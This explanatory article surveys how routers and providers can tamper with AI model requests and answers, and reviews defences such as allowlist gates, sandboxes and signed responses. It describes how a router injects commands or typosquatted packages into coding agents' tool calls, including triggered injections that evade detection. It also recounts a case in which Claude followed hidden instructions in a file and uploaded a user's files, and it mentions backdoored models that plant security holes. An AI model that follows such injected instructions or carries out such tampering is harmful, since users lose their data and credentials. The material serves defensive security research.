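# Trusted hardware and verifiable inference as protection against malicious AI model providers

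## Who handles a request to an AI model, and what each party could do to it

Most people who use a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives, do not run it themselves. Their software, the client, sends a prompt over the internet to a provider, which runs the model on the prompt, a step called inference, and sends back an answer. The model developer is the party that trained the model. Training produces the weights, the numbers that, with the program running them, determine how the model behaves. OpenAI and Anthropic are both developers and providers. When a developer publishes a model's weights, other companies also sell access to the model.

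The client sees the text that comes back and has to take nearly everything else on trust. Two families of techniques aim to reduce that trust. Trusted hardware is a processor that can isolate a running program from the machine's owner and sign a statement identifying the program. Verifiable inference is any method that lets someone else check that a stated model produced a given output. The value of each to a client depends on whom the client has reason to fear. Following a single request shows who those parties might be.

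### One request, there and back

A developer asks a coding agent to fix a failing build. The agent is a program that calls a model in a loop. It sends the model the task and a list of available tools, runs the tool calls the model returns, and sends back the results. A tool call is a structured instruction in the model's answer, such as a shell command, which the client's software executes. At this stage, the source files, earlier outputs, and the access key to which the request is billed are all in plain text on the developer's own machine.

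Many agents reach the provider through a router, a middleman service that forwards requests to one or more providers. People use a router because it is cheaper, takes a convenient form of payment, or sells models that the provider does not offer in the user's country. Applications commonly offer this option. *Rewriting the Response Path* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined the 60 most-used applications on OpenRouter, a large router, and found that 23 of the 25 for which a custom address or key would make sense allowed one.

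The agent's connection to the router uses TLS (Transport Layer Security), the protocol that also protects ordinary web browsing. The router decrypts the request on arrival, a step known as TLS termination. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the router then checks the customer's key, picks one of its own accounts with a provider, attaches that account's key, opens a second TLS connection and forwards the request. The whole exchange, including credentials, is in plain text inside the router, which can read and change any of it in both directions. Some requests pass through several such middlemen, each with the same power. *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that a strange response may then reveal a problem without showing who caused it.

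An AI model provider's service usually involves several firms. OpenAI's *Sub-processor list*, updated in June 2026, lists Cloudflare as the content delivery network for its API (the interface through which programs reach the model) and Microsoft, CoreWeave, Oracle, Google, Amazon and Cerebras as suppliers of cloud infrastructure. A content delivery network keeps servers close to users and commonly decrypts TLS traffic there, in which case it also handles plain text. The list does not show whether Cloudflare does this for API traffic. Firms that moderate content for OpenAI may also receive samples of the content its models flag.

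The request finally reaches the machine that runs the model. The model needs unencrypted text, so on ordinary hardware whoever administers the machine can read the request in its memory. The provider usually adds its own instructions (a system prompt) before the developer's, converts everything into tokens (the word fragments that models read and write, and that providers bill by), and runs the model's weights on them. The provider can change the request, the model and the output. A cloud company that owns the machine has the technical ability to do much the same, regardless of its contract.

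The response returns along the same route, and the router decrypts and re-encrypts it on the way. It contains prose for the developer and a tool call for the agent, and Luo and colleagues stress that the agent acts on the tool call. If the model writes a command to install one software package and the router substitutes the name of another, the agent installs the substituted package with all the developer's permissions.

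### Why TLS protects each hop and not the path

*RFC 9846* (Rescorla), the current TLS standard, describes a secure channel between two communicating peers. TLS authenticates the server, makes the data visible only to the endpoints, and exposes any modification by an outsider. Someone listening on the office network learns roughly how much data was sent and when, since TLS does not hide length, but nothing about the content. However, the router is an endpoint of two separate channels, acting as the server for the agent and as a client of the provider. TLS works as intended on both channels, but it does not ensure that the agent receives what the provider sent.

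Luo and colleagues call this the response-path integrity gap and attribute it to the architecture, so it exists even when the router is honest. Encrypting everything between the agent and the provider would close the gap, but it would also hide the fields the router needs for routing, unless the protocol separates those fields from the rest. Luo and colleagues also point out that a user who chooses a router has in effect agreed to let it read the traffic, but not edit it. Encryption can keep the router from reading the traffic, but to detect edits, the agent needs a way to check the answer. *Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu, Shou and colleagues, 2026) reports that no provider supplied such a check as of April 2026.

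### Three adversaries

A dishonest router controls the traffic between the user and the provider, but it can't change how an honest provider runs the model. Liu and colleagues found that nine of the 428 routers they tested injected malicious code. An honest router with a security hole poses the same threat, because an intruder who takes it over gains the same control.

A dishonest provider is a harder opponent, since it holds the weights, the keys and the users' data. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a design for proving inference, assumes a provider that is malicious without limit and may retry or abandon a proof as often as it likes. The more common case is probably a company that wants to spend less on computing than its customers are paying for. A cloud operator is a similar adversary with different motives. It may want to copy an honest provider's prompts or weights, so a provider on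 rented machines can itself need protection.

Someone could train a model to write sound code but leave a security hole when a certain phrase appears in the prompt. Because this behavior is built into the weights, it can cause harm even if the router forwards the request faithfully and the provider runs exactly the weights it advertised.

Papers on defences generally consider one of these opponents and assume the others are absent, so their success rates depend on that assumption. Xie and colleagues assume that the provider and the model are honest. Luo and colleagues do not consider a provider that controls the weights. Song allows for a malicious provider, but the proofs do not cover a model that strategically cuts its own reasoning short.

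### Four separate questions

A client has four questions to ask before relying on an answer, and people often mistake evidence about one for evidence about another.

1. Who can read the traffic? Suppose a law firm connects directly to a provider that stores nothing and lets no employee look. Its prompts are private. The model that answers may still be a cheaper one than the firm is paying for.

2. Did anyone alter the answer on the way? A router can pass on every byte untouched and meanwhile copy every password in the prompts into its own database.

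3. Did the provider run the computation it promised? It may have used the right weights at full precision, to the last digit, and the router may then have changed one letter in the name of the package to install.

4. Is the model itself safe? Suppose independent testers spend months on a published model and find nothing wrong with it. Their work tells the client little if the provider has retrained a copy and sells that under the same name.

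Even if a model runs in complete privacy, exactly as promised, and its answer arrives unaltered, a trigger planted in the model can still put a security hole in that answer.

### How a provider can cheat and look honest

The response usually contains a field with the model's name. The provider fills in that field, so *Ventor-QTest* (2026), a study of how to verify hosted models, treats it as evidence to preserve rather than as proof of the model's identity. The same is largely true of most other information the client receives. A router could also use many of the following tricks, and the client may have no way to tell whether the router or the provider is responsible.

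The plainest cheat is a smaller model. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, give the example of a model with 8 billion weights in place of its 70-billion sibling, and add that a provider might also swap models for operational reasons, when the one a customer asked for is overloaded. This is model substitution, and a careful provider does it only some of the time. If it sends a fraction ρ of requests to the cheap model, the client draws its answers from a mixture:

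$$P_{seen}(y|x) = (1-\rho)\,P_{promised}(y|x) + \rho\,P_{cheap}(y|x)$$

Here x is the prompt and y the answer. *API-TAIL* (2026) notes that as ρ shrinks, the mixture comes arbitrarily close to the honest distribution, and no single response reveals the substitution. A provider that can recognise test questions can hide the substitution even better by answering those with the real model and everything else with the cheap one.

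Quantization stores the same model's weights at lower precision, for instance in 4 bits each instead of 16, which cuts the memory they need to a quarter. It is a normal practice when the provider discloses it, and OpenRouter lets customers filter providers by precision. Undisclosed quantization is hard to identify because the outputs of honest providers also differ from each other. *Ventor-QTest* lists inference software, the grouping of requests into batches and low-level arithmetic as innocent sources of variation, so a small difference in output does not show that a provider is cheating.

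A provider can also save money by dropping the earlier turns of a long conversation before the model reads it. OpenRouter's *Message Transforms* describes a disclosed, optional feature that removes or truncates messages from the middle of a prompt until it fits the model's context window. A provider that does this silently can delete the developer's instruction that the agent leave the production database alone, and the model's answer will still read fluently.

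The client also cannot see the system prompt the model receives. The provider can replace it with a shorter one or add instructions that favour a particular product. Wu and colleagues found five routers that reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API for identical requests, but the counts alone were not enough to tell whether someone had added text or only overstated the count to increase the bill.

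Cheating on reasoning affects price most directly. Many current models work through a problem in a long internal text before answering, and most major providers hide that text but charge for it. In an example in *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025), the user saw a 326-token answer and was billed for another 2,624 tokens of reasoning. The provider can run the model at a lower reasoning effort than the customer selected. It can also overcharge, and *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) describes two ways to do this. The provider can report more tokens than the model generated, or it can pad the reasoning with repeated steps or filler, so that the customer is billed for an accurate count of useless tokens.

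Replay means returning a stored answer to the same or a similar earlier request. Caching is legitimate when customers know about it. Otherwise, they pay for a computation that never took place, and the answer may have been generated for a slightly different question.

Unlike everything above, data retention leaves no trace in the answers. A provider can store every conversation and still respond perfectly, so Wu and colleagues treat retention as something their measurements could not detect. Policies vary even among providers that are open about retention. OpenRouter's default setting permits providers that may store data, and OpenRouter notes that some keep prompts without training on them, to scan for abuse or for legal reasons. A client can choose a provider based on its policy but cannot check from the outside that the provider has deleted any data.

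### Hashes, signatures and commitments

Three cryptographic tools come up in nearly every defence against these cheats.

A hash function turns any file into a short string of fixed length. The same file always gives the same string, and with a secure hash function nobody can feasibly find two different files that give the same string. If a developer publishes the hash of its model's weights, anyone with a copy of the weights can check that every bit matches the developer's version.

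A digital signature uses a pair of keys, one that the signer keeps secret and one that it publishes. The signer computes a value from a message with the secret key, and anyone can check that value with the public key. If even one character of the message changes, the check fails. A valid signature shows which key signed the message but not whether the message is true, so a provider that serves the wrong model can still sign the result. Song rejects signed receipts as evidence against providers because the provider under suspicion is the one that signs them.

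A commitment is a short published value that fixes some data without revealing it, so the publisher cannot swap the data later. It mixes in a random number because a hash alone would let an outsider guess a short secret, such as a system prompt, hash the guess and compare. Song has the provider publish one value that fixes the weights, the number formats, the hidden prompts and the rule for choosing each next token. The provider must then prove that each answer is consistent with that value. A weight commitment covers only the weights.

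Cryptographic protection lets the client check a signature showing that an answer has not changed since it left the provider, or a proof that the weights the provider committed to produced it. Hardware protection runs the router's or the provider's software inside an enclave, a region of a processor that the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read or alter. The chip attests to what is running there. Client-side protection consists of rules and checks on the user's own machine, such as refusing any tool call outside an allowed list. It is the only kind that a user can put in place without the cooperation of a router or a provider.

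## What a client can enforce on its own machine

How much local protection a user needs depends partly on how often routers misbehave. Liu and colleagues made the first systematic count of how many do. They bought access to 28 paid routers through Shopify storefronts and the Chinese marketplaces Taobao and Xianyu, and collected 400 free ones from public communities. The methods and detailed figures given here come from Crosley (2026), who went through the full paper in *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*.

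### What 428 routers did

Liu and colleagues opened an account with each router and ran a coding agent through that router inside a sandbox, a closed-off environment that limits what a program can reach. The agent's tasks called for shell commands, package installations and file changes. The sandbox executed every tool call and recorded network connections, file changes and new processes. A separate analysis agent sorted the suspicious cases. The researchers counted a router as injecting code only if it had rewritten a tool call into a command or software package that an attacker controlled. One paid router and eight free ones did so.

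Some requests also contained canary credentials, which were keys to an Amazon cloud account that the researchers owned and monitored. Someone used the keys after they had passed through 17 of the free routers. Someone also emptied an Ethereum wallet holding less than $50 after its private key had passed through a free router. These incidents are weaker evidence against particular operators than the injection count. *The Cost of Proxies* (2026) notes that any router along the way could have leaked the key, and that automated credential scanners could have triggered the same alert.

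Two of the nine injecting routers hid the injection. One injected nothing during the first 50 requests. The other injected code only when the agent was running commands without asking the user (YOLO mode) and the project was written in Rust or Go. A customer who tried either router for an afternoon could easily have found nothing wrong. The researchers' tests may also have missed routers with other triggers, so nine is a minimum for this sample.

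The sample comes from the part of the market where problems are most likely. Most of the routers came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, and the study did not cover enterprise services or well-known routers such as OpenRouter. The paid group also had only 28 routers. Even if they had been chosen at random, one bad router among them would be consistent with a true rate of about 0.1% to 18%.

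An honest router can also expose its customers if it gets its own access from a malicious or insecure source. Liu and colleagues tested this by leaking one of their own OpenAI keys on Chinese forums and in chat groups where router operators gather. Strangers ran 100 million tokens through it, including more than seven sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The researchers also set up badly secured routers on 20 domains and 20 IP addresses. Other people's services sent about 2 billion tokens through these decoys, and the traffic contained 99 readable credentials across 440 Codex sessions. The users in those sessions had chosen only the first router in the chain and could not see where it forwarded their requests. In 401 of the 440 sessions, the agent was running tool calls without asking for approval, so a command rewritten by a router would have run immediately, even without any disguise.

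### A gate, a screen and a log

Liu and colleagues tested three client-side defences on commands they generated with scripts, so the results apply to known kinds of attack and not to the mix of attacks that occurs in practice.

The strongest of the three was a policy gate, which let a shell command run only if it fetched from listed domains and installed listed packages. It blocked all 500 samples in which the router had swapped a download address and all 500 in which the router had swapped a package name. It also blocked 10 of 1,000 harmless commands, all of them installer downloads from mirror sites not on the list.

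The package list matters as much as the domain list. An attacker can register the misspelt name `reqeusts` on a public registry and have the router change `pip install requests` to `pip install reqeusts`. The command still downloads from the trusted registry, so a gate that checks only domains lets it through.

An attacker who knows the gate's rule can satisfy it. When Liu and colleagues let the attacker host the malicious file on an allowed domain, or place a script on the user's machine and call it later with a harmless-looking command, the gate missed every sample.

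Anthropic had a similar problem with Claude Cowork, a desktop agent that runs code in a virtual machine and can contact only approved addresses, including Anthropic's own API. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a flaw that an outsider reported. A malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and the attacker's API key. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's other files to the attacker's Anthropic account. The filter allowed the upload because Anthropic's API was an approved address. Anthropic now regards approving an address as permitting every function reachable there, and its filter rejects any API key except the virtual machine's own.

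The gate also has to run. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the natural place for it is a hook, a script that the agent starts before each tool call. Crosley warns that the hook stops a call only if it returns a specific refusal. If the hook crashes or times out, the call goes on to the normal permission check, so in an auto-approved session it runs. A mistyped path in the settings file disables the gate without warning.

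The second defence, anomaly screening, scores each tool call by how unusual it looks, using features such as risky shell patterns and the randomness of the arguments. At a threshold that flagged 6.7% of harmless calls, it caught 89.0% of plain injections, 50.0% of package swaps and 50.9% of triggered injections. An agent that makes 200 tool calls a day would raise about 13 false alarms daily. At a stricter threshold that flagged 1% of harmless calls, it caught only 43.5% of plain injections and almost none of the package swaps, presumably because a one-letter misspelling barely changes the command.

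The local log doesn't prevent attacks, but after an incident the user can work out from it which sessions and credentials went through a bad router. Each entry takes about 1.26 KB and stores the request and response, the router's address, details of the TLS connection and a hash of the raw response. The log records only the response that arrived, so it can't show what the provider sent.

### What coding agents execute after tampering

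Liu and colleagues also passed rewritten tool calls to four agent programs. The programs accepted the format of nearly all the calls, and none checked where the response had come from. The test did not show whether the agents would run the calls. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured this.

SIDEL, a test system, puts a router controlled by the researchers between a coding agent and its model. The researchers recorded an unaltered run of the agent on a real bug-fixing task, then replayed the model's answers with exactly one altered, so that any change in behaviour came from the alteration. They wrote 400 malicious tool calls by hand, 100 each for running hostile code, introducing bugs, stealing private data and planting bad dependencies. Trying each call on three tasks gave 1,200 runs per setting. The agents were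 Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode.

The router tampered with answers in four ways, each harder to spot than the last. It replaced the whole answer with the malicious call, appended the call to the genuine answer, or rewrote the explanation so that the call seemed to belong. The fourth method used the model to regenerate the entire answer, which left no boundary between original and inserted text for a reviewer to notice.

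No agent blocked any malicious calls at any level. The agents in those runs were set to act without asking for approval, but the more cautious built-in settings did no better. For instance, Claude Code's planning mode should be read-only, but only an instruction to the model enforces this, and a tool call that the router inserts never passes through the model. Some agents can also have a second model review each action, but those review requests travelled through the same router, which could tamper with them too. Fu and colleagues do not make clear whether the reviews failed because of tampering or because the reviewers found nothing wrong.

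The number of blocked calls stayed at zero when the model behind Claude Code was changed to DeepSeek-V4-Pro, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Kimi-2.7 Code or Qwen3.6-Plus. A user judging by results would probably have noticed little, because the share of completed tasks fell by 0.91 percentage points with the two DeepSeek models and by about 7.3 points with the others.

Fu and colleagues then added two outside checks to Claude Code. One was an allowlist of domains and packages, much like the gate above. The other was a reviewing model that the client contacted at its provider without going through the router. The ranges below cover the four ways of tampering.

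| Check | Malicious calls stopped | Harmless calls as a share of everything blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Allowlist | 30.8–44.1% | 29.7–43.9% |
| Review by DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 39.8–64.4% | 21.1–25.9% |
| Review by DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39.1–62.1% | 9.0–14.3% |
| Review by Kimi-2.7 Code | 40.3–49.9% | 41.0–53.2% |
| Review by Qwen3.6-Plus | 50.8–64.0% | 14.9–20.4% |

An allowlist that stopped every attack in one study stopped fewer than half in the other, probably mostly because the attacks were different. Liu and colleagues swapped download addresses and package names, which are what such a list checks. In SIDEL, a quarter of the calls introduced bugs, and many others wrote or edited files without naming any domain or package. The reviewing models did better overall, but edits to existing files, which made up 49 of the 400 malicious calls, never triggered a review. The results also come from only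 three tasks and a set of hand-written attacks, so the percentages could be quite different elsewhere.

### Asking the user, and confining the agent

Fu and colleagues did not test Claude Code in the setting where it asks the user about each command, so their zero results don't show how well an attentive user would do. One of their injected commands downloaded a script from a remote site and ran it in the middle of an unrelated bug fix. A programmer who read the approval prompt for that command should have refused it.

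Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission prompts and paid less attention the more prompts they saw. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported a rate of 97%. Most of those prompts were probably for safe, routine commands, so the rate alone does not prove carelessness, but it does suggest that users would usually approve a rewritten command with a plausible explanation.

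Anthropic responded by making auto mode, in which a model does much of the checking, the default on several of its plans. The company reports that auto mode matched or beat manual review on every measure it tested. This may well be an improvement for users connected directly to Anthropic, but auto mode offers little protection against a malicious router, since it was one of the settings in which Claude Code ran every injected call in SIDEL.

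A sandbox limits what a command can do whether or not anyone is watching. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes the one in Claude Code, which uses operating system features to impose two limits on every command and any program it starts. The command can change files only inside the project's folder, and it can reach the internet only through a proxy outside the sandbox that checks each address against a list. Both limits are needed, because a hijacked command with open network access could send off the user's SSH keys, the files used to log in to other machines, and one with open file access could break out of the sandbox and reach the network.

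In Anthropic's internal use, the sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%, because commands inside the limits no longer needed approval. But Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, since each new capability needs configuring.

A sandbox works well against a rewritten download command, which either fails to reach its server or can damage only what is inside the sandbox. It does not prevent tampering that stays inside the project. Luo and colleagues show this with a bug fix in Django, a widely used web framework. The correct fix kept a line that neutralises untrusted text before placing it on a web page. The router replaced one function on that line with another that skips this step, which lets an attacker run scripts in visitors' browsers. The edit touched only a project file, contacted no server and installed nothing. The tests passed,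 Claude Code reported a verified fix, and the result was the same with all five models tested. On a larger set of programming exercises, 99.7% of the tampered solutions that passed the public tests contained the planted weakness.

### Why the answer cannot show where it came from

These checks can judge whether a tool call looks dangerous, but none can establish who wrote it, and better detectors would not change that. Suppose the client sends a request *q* and receives an answer *r′*. Any check it runs on the answer is some function V(*q*, *r′*). The provider may have written *r′*, or it may have written a different answer *r* that the router replaced with *r′*. The inputs to V are the same in both cases, so V gives the same verdict.

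Asking again through the same router doesn't show whether the first answer was genuine, since the router controls the second answer too. Asking the provider directly gives a genuine answer to compare, but model output is usually partly random, so two genuine answers to the same question often differ. The client needs something the router cannot forge, such as a signature from the provider.

Luo and colleagues tested existing detectors on the tampered code, allowing each one to flag 5% of honest answers. The best detector, which looks for text that a language model rates as improbable, caught 30% of the tampered programming exercises and 9% of the tampered Django fixes. A rule-based policy caught none. The router had produced valid, ordinary-looking code, so the detectors had little to find.

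Comparing many answers at once works somewhat better. In the hardest version of the attack, the router made its edit and then had the genuine model rewrite the surrounding text to match. A statistical test of whether two batches of answers come from the same model still flagged 54.2% of these runs, compared with the 5% expected by chance. Luo and colleagues take this result as a sign of how well the tampering blends in, but it shows that a statistical test can often detect the tampering. The rewriting also roughly doubles the tokens on each altered turn, which a customer who watches the provider's bill might notice. Neither clue helps an agent that must decide immediately whether to run a particular command.

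### Copying leaves nothing to find

A router that only copies data is even harder to catch. It leaves the response unchanged (*r′* = *r*), so even a perfect test for altered answers would not detect it. Signed responses would not help either, because the router reads any secret in the request before the provider receives it.

A canary credential can reveal a theft afterwards, because using a key leaves a record in the account it opens. Liu and colleagues found their 17 routers this way. A thief who copies a key leaves no record until they use it, and someone who copies a contract or source code may never leave one.

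The practical defence is to send the provider less data. Coding agents read configuration files and command output as they work, and anything they read, including passwords, can go into the next request. *The Cost of Proxies* recommends moving every key that an AI tool can reach into a secrets manager, a program that stores credentials and hands them out on request. Anthropic does something similar with the web version of Claude Code, which works on code stored at GitHub. The agent's sandbox holds only a limited credential. A proxy outside the sandbox checks that credential and the requested operation, for instance that the agent is pushing only to the agreed branch, and then attaches the real GitHub token. The token never enters the sandbox, so the agent cannot read it and put it in a prompt.

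Users can also avoid third-party routers by connecting directly to the provider or running the router software themselves. Running a router has its own risks, because it stores the keys to every provider in one place. In March 2026, attackers released malicious versions of LiteLLM, a popular open-source router, that collected credentials. That August, LiteLLM's maintainers disclosed a separate flaw that let any logged-in user make the router send its provider keys to an address the user chose.

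Keeping credentials out of prompts does not protect the other material that the model must read to do its job, such as source code. A user who stops trusting a router can replace every key that passed through it, but cannot take back the code. Xie and colleagues move the part of the router that handles plain text into an enclave to keep this material from the router's operator.

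## Signed answers: proving that a response came from the provider

Email had this problem long before AI models did. A message passes through several mail servers, any of which can change it, and the recipient sees only what the last one delivers. The usual remedy is DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail), in which the sender's domain signs each outgoing message and publishes the matching public key in DNS, the internet's directory of domain names. The recipient's mail server uses that key to check the signature. The servers in between can still read the message, but if one of them changes a signed part, the check fails.

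Liu and colleagues propose the same arrangement for AI models, and Luo and colleagues built a version of it called sign-c. The provider signs its answer, the router forwards the answer with its signature, and the client checks the signature before acting on the answer.

### What the provider has to sign

In *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, Liu and colleagues propose that providers sign the model's name, the tool's name, the tool's arguments, the finish reason and a nonce. The arguments contain the shell command. The tool's name matters because text that is harmless when written to a file can be dangerous when run as a command. The finish reason is a short code for why the model stopped writing, such as to call a tool, and a router can change it to make an agent repeat a step. Signing the model's name prevents a router from hiding that it sent the request to a cheaper model from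 the same provider.

A nonce is a random value that the client sends with one request and never uses again. Without it, a router could store a genuine signed answer and return it later. For example, a command to delete a build folder may be sensible when it is signed but destroy someone's work if the router returns it days later, and the signature would still be valid. The client therefore rejects any answer that does not carry the nonce it just sent.

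*The AIRP Provenance Seal and Serving Register* (Flores, 2026) proposes a similar scheme that also signs a hash of the request the provider received. Without that hash, a router could replace the client's question with its own and pass back a genuine signed answer to the wrong question. The proposal is an individual submission to the IETF, the internet standards body, which has not adopted it.

The client has to check the signature before it runs a tool call, because a later check cannot undo an action such as deleting a file. It also has to check the signature against the key of the provider it meant to contact. If it used whatever key the answer specified, a router could sign a forged answer with a key it had created, and the check would pass.

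### Why signing the raw text fails

The simplest scheme would sign the exact bytes of the answer, but honest routers routinely change those bytes. Many routers parse the answer and write it out again, which may reorder the fields or remove spaces. The command in the answer is the same, but the hash is different, so the check fails. A client that rejected all these answers would be unusable, and its user would soon turn the check off.

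Luo and colleagues tested how much of a response to sign, using 439 pairs of genuine and tampered responses. Signing the raw bytes made genuine responses fail verification when a router reordered a field, and signing the model's explanatory text along with its tool calls made them fail when a router reformatted them. Signing less than the full tool call let tampered responses pass.

Flores prefers to sign the answer exactly as the provider served it, after removing any compression, because two programs may include different parts of an answer when checking the same signature and so get different results. This works if routers pass answers along unchanged, but a router that rewrites the format would invalidate every signature.

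### How sign-c works

sign-c adds a small program at each end of the connection. A gateway runs on the provider's side, in front of the model, and a shim runs next to the agent on the user's machine. The user connects the agent to the shim, and neither the agent nor the model needs to change.

When the model finishes an answer, the gateway reduces it to a canonical form, a standard version that contains only what determines the agent's actions. It consists of the tool calls in order, each with its identifier, name and arguments, followed by the finish reason. Spacing and field order disappear at this step. The gateway then puts together four values:

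$$b = \langle s,\ t,\ H(\kappa(q)),\ H(\kappa(c)) \rangle$$

Here *s* identifies the session, *t* is the turn within it, *q* is the request, *c* is the part of the answer that the agent will execute, κ produces the canonical form and H is a hash function. The gateway signs *b* and attaches the signature to the answer. The session and turn serve as a nonce.

The shim computes the same four values from its own copies of the request and the answer. It passes the tool calls to the agent only if the values match and the provider's signature is valid. If the router has changed `pip install requests` to `pip install reqeusts`, the last hash is different and the shim discards the answer. The shim also signs each outgoing request with its own key, so that the gateway can detect whether the router has rewritten the question.

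A router could delete the signature to make the client think that the provider does not sign its answers. Email defends against the equivalent trick with DMARC, which lets a domain publish what receivers should do with mail that fails authentication. sign-c uses pinning, in which the shim stores the provider's public key in advance, along with a note that the provider signs its answers, and treats a missing signature as a failure. The router can then only deliver the genuine tool calls or deliver nothing, which the user will notice.

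The shim has to get the pinned key from somewhere the router does not control. It can fetch the key directly from the provider's website, or it can come with the key already included. Pinning does not help a user who gets a ready-made client from the router's operator, such as a reseller, because the operator could put its own key inside.

The signed values do not explicitly include the model's name. Luo and colleagues rely on the pinned key to detect when a router sends the request to a different model. This presumably works only if a provider's models sign with different keys, or if the signed form of the request includes the model's name.

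sign-c can also encrypt the body of each message between the shim and the gateway, which Luo and colleagues call sealing. The model's name and the other fields the router needs remain readable. The router then no longer sees the source code and passwords in a prompt. The encryption ends at the gateway, so the provider still sees everything. Luo and colleagues measured how long sealing takes but did not evaluate how well it prevents leaks.

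### The tests of sign-c

Luo and colleagues first measured the damage a router could do without sign-c, running all traffic from five models through new-api, a popular open-source router. In the Django bug fixes, the router rewrote one edit to introduce a security weakness. This was possible for 12 of the 18 bugs they tried, which gave about 60 runs. The hidden security check failed in 69.0% of those runs, compared with 10.5% when the router left the answer alone. The altered fixes passed the public tests in 51.7% of runs, compared with about 60% for unaltered ones, so a developer would have had little warning from the tests.

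Luo and colleagues describe the 69.0% as occurring while the public tests still passed, but the figure covers all the tampered runs, including the roughly half that failed those tests. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be from about 58% to 77%.

The problem extends beyond code. On the Agent Security Bench, which covers agents with ten different jobs, tampering redirected the agent in 89.1% of tasks. Prompt injection, in which the attacker puts instructions into the text the model reads, succeeded in 42.6%. Luo and colleagues caution that the two figures are not directly comparable, because prompt injection has to get the model to follow the attacker's instructions, while a router changes the answer after the model has finished.

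Sign-c was also tested with Claude Opus 4.6 on AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, office, chat and travel tasks. Tampering succeeded in 74.6% of cases without a defence and in none with sign-c. Four defences that run only on the agent's side left the success rate between 45.6% and 52.9%. The agent completed between 37.9% and 71.9% of its tasks with those defences, 80.9% with sign-c, and 87.2% when nobody was attacking it.

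The shim also rejected all 353 tampered programming exercises and all 58 tampered Django fixes. It accepted all the genuine originals and all 694 genuine AgentDojo answers. sign-c added a median of 2.97 milliseconds to an answer that took a median of 17.8 seconds, or 0.0167%.

The perfect rejection rate is not very surprising, because the router did not have the key and none of the tests involved a stolen key or a corrupted shim. The absence of false rejections is more informative, since it depends on how routers reformat answers, but the tests covered only reordered fields and changed spacing on new-api. Luo and colleagues did not test routers that reassemble streamed answers or convert one provider's format into another's. Services that offer many providers' models through one interface must often convert formats, so honest answers may fail verification more often there.

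sign-c also leaves the model's prose unsigned. A person who copies a command out of the explanation and runs it by hand gets no protection from the signature. Neither does an agent that runs code embedded in the text, unless someone extends the canonical form to include that code. Sealing should expose changes to the prose too, because this kind of encryption fails if anyone alters the encrypted text, but Luo and colleagues do not claim this.

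### Routers that are allowed to edit

Some routers have good reasons to change the prompts and answers that pass through them. For example, a company's own gateway might add a safety policy to every prompt and remove customers' names from every answer. Under sign-c, a changed prompt looks like tampering. *AEX* (Guan, 2026) proposes a scheme that lets approved routers make such changes openly.

AEX adds one field to an ordinary answer, containing a signed statement. Guan calls this an attestation, although it needs no special hardware. The statement covers the whole answer, including the prose, after a standard step that fixes the field order, spacing and number format.

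The client chooses whether the statement must cover its whole request, everything except certain fields, or only certain fields. In the last case, the statement also records which of those fields the request left empty, so a router cannot add, for example, a list of tools to a request that had none.

A router that edits the request signs a receipt with the request's hash before and after the edit. Suppose the client's request has hash A. The company gateway adds its policy and signs a receipt that A became B. A second router fills in default settings and signs a receipt that B became C. The provider then signs a statement linking A, C and its answer. The client checks that the receipts lead from A to C without a gap and that it trusts every signer. Receipts for edits to the answer work in much the same way, starting from the provider's signature on the original answer.

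However, the client sees only hashes of the versions in between. It learns that the company gateway changed the prompt but not what the gateway added, and a receipt does not show that the change was reasonable. A dishonest router that the client has approved can replace a command and sign a receipt for the change. With sign-c the client has to trust only the provider, while with AEX it has to trust every router that it allows to edit. This seems reasonable for a company's own gateway, but a reseller from an online marketplace should not be approved.

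Guan tested AEX on a single computer with a simulated provider. All 100 measured runs passed the checks, which took a median of 0.5 to 1.5 milliseconds depending on the setup. The tests show that the protocol can work, but they did not include a real model or a commercial router.

### Streamed answers

Providers often send an answer in pieces as the model writes it. They cannot sign the whole answer until the last piece is ready, so an agent that runs each tool call as soon as it arrives will act before it can check the signature.

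The pieces also have to stay in order. Suppose the model asks the agent to back up a database and then change its structure. If a router drops the first tool call, the second is still exactly what the model wrote, and running it could lose data. AEX guards against this with a chain of hashes:

$$chain_0 = H(r, e), \qquad chain_i = H(chain_{i-1},\ H(i, C_i))$$

Here *r* is the hash of the client's request, *e* is the hash of the request after any approved edits, and C_i is the *i*th piece of the answer. Each value depends on everything before it, so removing, adding or swapping a piece changes the final value, which the provider signs.

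The provider can also sign the chain partway through, at what AEX calls a checkpoint. If no router has edited the stream, a client could then safely run a tool call that a checkpoint covers without waiting for the rest of the answer. Otherwise, the client has to wait for the final signature. If that signature never arrives, the client can still tell which part of the answer a checkpoint verified.

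Flores uses two signatures. The first arrives before the answer and covers the provider, the model's name, the client's nonce and the hash of the request, so the client can reject the wrong model before showing the user any text. The second arrives at the end and covers the content. Flores also requires the client to reject anything that comes after the final signature, because a careless program might check that signature and then display or run whatever the router had added after it.

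sign-c has no checkpoints. Its signature covers the finish reason, which the model settles only at the end, so the shim has to hold every tool call until then. The delay is probably small in most cases, because an agent can't run a tool call until all its arguments have arrived anyway. It matters more when one answer contains several tool calls and the agent could have started the first while the model was writing the others.

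### What a valid signature leaves open

A signature shows who sent an answer, but not what computation produced it. The signature is valid even if the provider ran a cheap model and signed the name of an expensive one, or if the model itself wrote a harmful command.

Flores accepts this but argues that signing still helps, because if the provider lies, the customer has a false claim that the provider cannot deny making. This partly answers Song's objection that the suspected provider signs its own receipts. But the customer still has to show that the claim was false with other evidence, such as a proof of the computation. The signed model name also has to be specific. If a provider uses one name for several versions of a model, the signed claim doesn't identify which one answered.

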